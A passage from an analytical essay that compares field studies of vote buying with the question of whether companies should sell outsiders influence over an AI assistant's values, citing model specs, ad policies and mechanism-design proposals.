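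Most people agreed to the first promise. In the council race, where payments were small, it reduced switching by 10.9 percentage points from the 47.1% rate among people who had received no invitation. In the races for mayor and vice-mayor, where candidates paid several times as much, it had almost no effect.

The second promise worked significantly less well. Hicken and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how obliged a gift will make them feel. Someone who would otherwise have refused the money may take it because he trusts himself to ignore it, and then find that he can't when he votes.

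Voters can switch for many other reasons, and these voters reported their own choices, perhaps inaccurately. *Response Bias in Survey Measures of Voter Behavior* reports a field experiment in Benin in which survey answers suggested that a programme had worked as intended, while the official results showed no effect. Hicken and colleagues reply that people who wanted to please the interviewers would have hidden their switches in the race for mayor at least as much as in the council race. This is a fair answer, but official results would have been better evidence.

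The Ugandan campaign that Blattman and colleagues studied was far larger. In the three weeks before the 2016 election, a coalition of civil society groups sent activists to 1,427 villages with leaflets and held three meetings in each. At the last meeting, it invited the village to resolve not to sell votes. The researchers assigned two-thirds of 918 parishes, each a group of villages, to have the campaign in at least some of their villages. They varied how much of each parish the campaign reached to see whether it also affected nearby villages.

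The activists wanted villages to reject vote selling, but only a third of the resolutions that villages adopted did so outright. In the rest, villages urged people to "eat widely, but vote wisely", meaning they should take the gifts and vote for whomever they liked. In about half of the meetings, a local official, candidate, broker or other influential person argued in favour of vote buying.

Challengers responded to the campaign by buying more votes, both in the villages it reached and in neighbouring ones, while incumbents bought as many as before. Challengers' brokers said they saw a chance to compete in places that incumbents had dominated. Incumbents' brokers did not warn their candidates about the campaign, probably because they feared that the candidates would move the money elsewhere.

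In parishes where the campaign reached every polling station, the president's share of the vote fell by 3.2 percentage points and that of sitting members of parliament by 4.2 points. The president had recovered by the 2021 election. A year after the campaign, pupils in primary schools near the places it reached scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in tests. Politicians who had faced a closer race may have worked harder afterwards. If so, voters got better services from an election in which the campaign led candidates to buy more votes.

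In São Tomé and Príncipe, a similar campaign had helped the incumbent. The results may differ because a campaign that makes gifts less effective hurts the side that relies on them more. Vicente thinks challengers in São Tomé and Príncipe relied on vote buying more than incumbents did, whereas in Uganda incumbents bought most of the votes.

Informing voters can also lead politicians to buy more votes. In Cruz, Keefer and Labonne's *Buying Informed Voters*, researchers told voters in the Philippines about development funds that their mayors could spend, and the candidates knew the voters were being told. The information threatened the mayors' support, and they responded by buying more votes where voters had been informed.

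Investigating politicians may work better than lecturing voters. In *Does Combating Corruption Reduce Clientelism?* (2023), Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues studied anti-corruption audits assigned at random by the Brazilian authorities. The audits reduced both politicians' campaign handouts and citizens' requests to them for private benefits. This also fits the view that the law should concentrate on buyers.

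### From illegal sales to a legal market

A defender of vote markets can object that all the field studies describe a black market. Buyers have to work through brokers, sellers cannot compare prices openly, and neither can go to court if the other cheats. In a legal market with registered contracts, like Holbo's, nobody would need to pretend to be illiterate or rely on a stranger's sense of obligation. Prohibition makes many trades more dangerous and less honest, so some of what researchers have found is probably an effect of the ban.

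But legalisation could also lead to much more vote buying than there is today. Buyers would have more reason to buy if they could enforce their contracts, and people who now refuse to sell because it is illegal might accept.

Some of these findings depend less than others on vote buying being illegal. The ban did not cause the Brazilian families' need, and drought would make a legal offer hard for them to refuse too. Voters in the experiments by Leight and colleagues became more lenient towards the politician who paid them, even though accepting the payment broke no law. Khemani's results are harder to apply to legal vote selling. The municipalities she studied may have had poor clinics because of clientelism in general, which might have continued whether or not vote selling was legal.

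The studies also provide little evidence about well-off sellers. A poor Ugandan farmer who takes several days' income from a broker he has known for years is in a very different position from a dentist who sells to the highest bidder. Little is known about why the dentist would sell or how she would treat the winner afterwards. Freiman can fairly say that nobody has shown that a regulated market in a rich country would produce worse results, but no modern democracy appears to have tried one, so his opponents can reply that its safety is also unproven.

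## Which grounds apply to paying for influence over AI values

AI values are the priorities and standards of conduct that training gives an AI system. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions for hundreds of millions of people. The company that trains it decides which requests it should refuse, how it should handle political disputes and how far it should consider people other than the user. If a company let outsiders pay to change these values, the buyers would gain influence over people who never agreed to the sale, as Sarah's buyer did when he paid her £100 to vote Leave. But nobody would cast a vote, so some objections to vote sales might not apply.

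### What a buyer could pay to change

Two leading AI companies publish descriptions of the values they want their models to have. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) covers its general-access Claude models, but some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reorganised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses that build products on its models direct those products within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

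Some of the Spec's rules are much harder to change than others. Under an earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a shop can tell its assistant not to mention rival shops, and a user can get the model to swear by asking it to talk like a pirate. Neither the shop nor the user can switch off the rule against helping people make biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found this ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

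A buyer might therefore pay for a fixed rule that applies to everyone, a default that users can change, or control over only the buyer's own assistant.

### How outsiders influence models now

Members of the public have had some influence without paying. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who each read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their rankings. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

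OpenAI's researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The participants gave advice, but OpenAI's staff make the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company may propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text.

Money already buys two limited kinds of influence. Businesses that pay to build on OpenAI's models can direct their own products, as the shop does. Advertisers can buy space near ChatGPT's answers, but OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises "answer independence", meaning that ads will not affect the answers.

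OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults using the free version or the cheapest paid one. By August it had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company labels each ad, separates it from the answer and keeps ads away from topics such as health and politics, and when several ads suit a conversation, it shows the most relevant one first.

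The 2025 Model Spec also forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should explain that the free plan may be enough. So OpenAI itself holds that neither advertisers nor its sales targets should influence what ChatGPT tells people.

### What researchers have proposed

Computer scientists have designed auctions in which money would affect what a language model writes. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) imagine an airline and a holiday resort that both want to shape the same advertisement. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, according to a set of probabilities. Each advertiser supplies its own model and a bid, and the auction combines the models' probabilities.

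Suppose the airline bids $3 and the resort bids $1. In the simplest version, the airline's model gets three-quarters of the weight. If that model gives the word "Fly" an 80% chance of coming next and the resort's model gives it 20%, the combined chance is 65%, compared with 50% if the weights were equal. Dütting and colleagues contrast their auction with methods that use no money and treat every participant equally.

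*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) presents an auction in which advertisers pay to pull a model's replies towards their own preferences. The auction is designed for space that a website or chatbot has set aside for commercial content, though the paper notes that it could merge the output of models in other contexts. The paper suggests that the same method could settle other disagreements about how a model should behave, as long as it is "reasonable to charge monetary payments", which is the question at issue in the debate about vote sales.

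More recent work still focuses on advertising. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) proposes a mechanism that lets bids influence each part of a reply and is meant to keep the reply faithful to what the model would otherwise have written. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. None of these designs is a plan to sell the basic values of a public assistant.

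Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, come closer, because their groups pay to shape the training of one shared model. They have in mind groups with the same core values and slightly different needs, such as hospitals in one city. Each group reports its size and how highly it rates different answers. The company then trains the model to make this total as large as possible:

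(size of each group × how much its members value the model, added up) − a penalty for moving too far from the original model

Sun and colleagues weight each group by its size and have all groups rate answers on the same limited scale, so a rich hospital can't gain influence by offering more money. The payments are meant to stop groups from exaggerating. A hospital that values short answers at 1 and long ones at 0.6 could otherwise pull the model towards short answers by claiming that long ones are worthless. Each group is therefore charged roughly the value that the others lose because of its report, so that no group can do better than to report honestly.

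### Who has to live with the result

The inequality argument depends on the fact that an election binds people who took no part in buying or selling votes. Tobin and the other writers who developed it were discussing elections, so applying it to AI means arguing by analogy. Suppose an association of landlords has $10 million to spend on making AI systems more favourable to landlords. How many people it affects depends on what it buys:

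| What the landlords pay for | Whom it affects | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant for their own offices that argues their side | Tenants who receive its letters | Few of their tenants, but they all know whose side it is on |
| Labelled ads beside answers about housing | Users of the free and cheapest versions | Anyone who ignores the ads or pays for a better version |
| A default in a public assistant that favours landlords | Users who keep the default, and people they deal with | Users who notice it and change it |
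| A fixed rule with the same effect | All users, and people they deal with | Users who notice it and switch to another assistant |

The first purchase is much like hiring a lawyer. Natalie, the activist who paid her friend Mary to vote, can tell her own assistant to write leaflets for the Democrats without deciding what anyone else's assistant will write. The inequality argument gives little reason to stop people from customising their own assistants, except that the rich may be able to afford better ones, as they can with lawyers.

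The last two purchases are more like buying votes, but defenders of markets have a good reply. A user who dislikes an assistant can choose another, while a citizen who voted for the losing side still has to obey the government. OpenAI reasons similarly when it gives business customers wide freedom, trusting that those who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors.

This reply works best when users can see what is wrong. If an assistant refused to discuss rent at all, Grace, the hungry voter whose landlord had power over her, would notice and try a different one. If it answered politely but never mentioned that she could challenge a rent increase, she might not know she had anything to complain about. Competition also wouldn't protect her if the landlords had paid every major company.

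It also doesn't help people who aren't customers. Suppose Grace applies for a flat and the owner uses an assistant to choose between applicants. If she loses the flat because of a rule that someone paid for, she can't avoid the rule by changing her own software, because the owner decides which assistant to use. The inequality argument is therefore strongest against paid influence over how an assistant treats people other than its user.

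An AI company has less power than a government, which can enforce its decisions with fines and prisons. An assistant's bias in favour of landlords does not by itself force anyone to do anything, but it could if courts or benefits offices used the assistant to make decisions.

Unlike votes, influence over AI values is also unequal to begin with. Companies often train models on the judgments of paid workers who compare answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if these workers are not representative of society, pooling their judgments already amounts to a rule about whose preferences count. Buying influence over AI values does not break a rule like one person, one vote, but someone who values equal opportunity for influence can still object that the landlords' purchase would make an existing inequality worse.

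### A majority for about $250

The objection from low prices depends on a decision being divided among many people, each with little chance of changing the outcome. Influence over AI values is not usually divided this way, but a company could divide it by letting a public panel make binding decisions.

Suppose a panel of 1,001 people votes on a rule that would cost each of them $20, and a business that would profit from the rule offers to buy their votes. If each of the other 1,000 members is equally likely to vote either way, a member has about a 2.5% chance of casting the deciding vote. Selling her vote therefore costs her about 50 cents on average. The business can buy a majority for about $250, although the rule would cost the panel $20,020 in total.

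The rule would also apply to people outside the panel. If it cost 100 million other users $20 each, they would lose $2 billion, but that loss would not affect what the members charged. Members who disliked answering dishonestly would ask for more, but even if each wanted an extra $20, buying a majority would cost only about $10,300.

OpenAI's participants only gave advice, so their answers are worth less to a buyer. If the company adopted one in ten of a panel's proposals, a member's price would fall from 50 cents to 5 cents, but the buyer would have only a one in ten chance of getting anything for the money.

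A buyer would also need to check that the members kept their promises. OpenAI released a dataset from its exercise for other researchers to use. If such a dataset included people's written reasons, a buyer could tell each seller to use an unusual phrase and then search for it. Wisconsin prevents the same trick in elections by banning identifying marks on ballots. A company that gave a panel real power would need a similar precaution, such as publishing the rankings without the reasons.

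Buyers could also target the workers who compare answers for training, since there may be many of them and each has only a small effect on the model. Dütting and colleagues observe that this training method assumes the workers report their real preferences. Some workers may also need money badly, so the vulnerability argument could apply to them, as it could to poor panel members. As with votes, that would be a better reason to pay them properly and punish the buyers than to punish the workers.

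Neither argument applies in the same way if the company itself sells a change to its model. A large company doesn't sell out of hunger, and it makes the whole decision, so it won't accept 50 cents on the grounds that its choice probably makes no difference. But it may still sell for far too little. If the landlords' rule would cost the company $5 million in lost customers, it would gain by accepting $6 million, even if tenants lost $2 billion. The company would be ignoring the tenants' losses, just as someone who sells her vote for 80 cents ignores her fellow citizens' losses.

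Users' poverty might matter more than sellers' poverty. OpenAI shows ads only to people on its free and cheapest plans, and people on the free plan can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. If a company sold influence over answers on the same terms, poorer people would get the advice landlords had paid to influence, and richer people would pay to avoid it. OpenAI has promised not to let ads influence answers, but paid influence of this kind could harm the poor without anyone buying anything from them.

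### Bribing the company

Mill argues that a vote is a public trust because it gives the voter power over other people. A single voter has very little of this power, while a company that trains a widely used assistant has much more. If power over others creates a trust, the company seems a better example of a trustee than the voter. Paying the company to change a fixed rule would then be closer to bribing an official than to buying Sarah's vote.

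The company could object that it is a private business and its model is its own property. But a widely used model gives its owner power over other people, unlike a house, which was Mill's example of property. A newspaper is a better comparison. A newspaper may openly support landlords, and a company may openly sell an assistant designed for them. Readers and users who know about the bias can allow for it.

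Secret payments are much harder to defend, especially after a company has promised not to be influenced by them. OpenAI's promise of answer independence serves a similar purpose to a judge's promise not to take money from the parties, because users can't see why the model gave one answer rather than another. If OpenAI secretly took the landlords' money, it would break that promise even if the answers were accurate.

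The trust argument does not show that all paid influence is wrong. A charity for blind people might openly pay a company to make its assistant better at describing pictures. The payment would change what the company worked on but would not require it to act against its users. This is like Ruth taking $50 to vote for the honest candidate for sheriff. The company would still have a conflict of interest if the charity later asked for something worse, which is a reason to publish the agreement.

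It also matters who takes the money. If the landlords bribed one employee, she would betray her employer as well as its users, and colleagues in other departments might stop the change. If the company itself took the money, its internal review would offer much less protection, because everyone reviewing the change would work for the seller.

The comparison with officials also suggests different remedies. Secret ballots make votes harder to buy, but secrecy would help a company hide a sale of influence. The public needs to see how the company makes decisions, just as constituents need to see how their legislators vote. Regulators enforcing a law against selling influence over AI values would also have only a few companies to watch, rather than millions of voters.

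Publishing a document like the Model Spec helps, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow it. A company could also change the training without changing the document. Outsiders would therefore need to test the models as well as read the document. OpenAI has released a set of tests based on the Spec, but any set with few questions about housing could miss a bias in favour of landlords.

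### Meaning and honest opinions

The degradation argument applies least well here. Few people use an AI assistant to express commitment to their community, as Karlan and Sunstein think voters do when they vote, and no tradition treats a say over an assistant's values as a mark of citizenship. A public panel might acquire that meaning if it made important decisions for many years.

Selling influence over an assistant's answers could still spoil them, because answers that anyone can pay to influence are little use as advice. OpenAI gives a similar reason for keeping ads separate from answers. In March 2026 the company reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence about selling answers, because the ads were separate from the answers and OpenAI chose the measures. If people did lose confidence in an assistant's answers, the harm would be the loss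 of reliable advice, not an insult to their fellow citizens.

Lippert-Rasmussen's objection relies instead on the fact that in a vote, a group asks all its members the same question. If the company asks a panel member which rule she thinks best and she takes 50 cents to give a particular answer, she presents a paid answer as her opinion. An airline that bids to have its name in an advertisement doesn't do this, because nobody takes its bid for an opinion about what the advertisement should contain.

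The payments that Sun and colleagues propose would give each hospital a reason to say what it really wants, which is the opposite of what the bribe does on Lippert-Rasmussen's camping trip. His objection therefore does not apply to the hospitals. But the design counts only the groups that take part, and these may not include the hospitals' patients, who would have to live with the model's advice.
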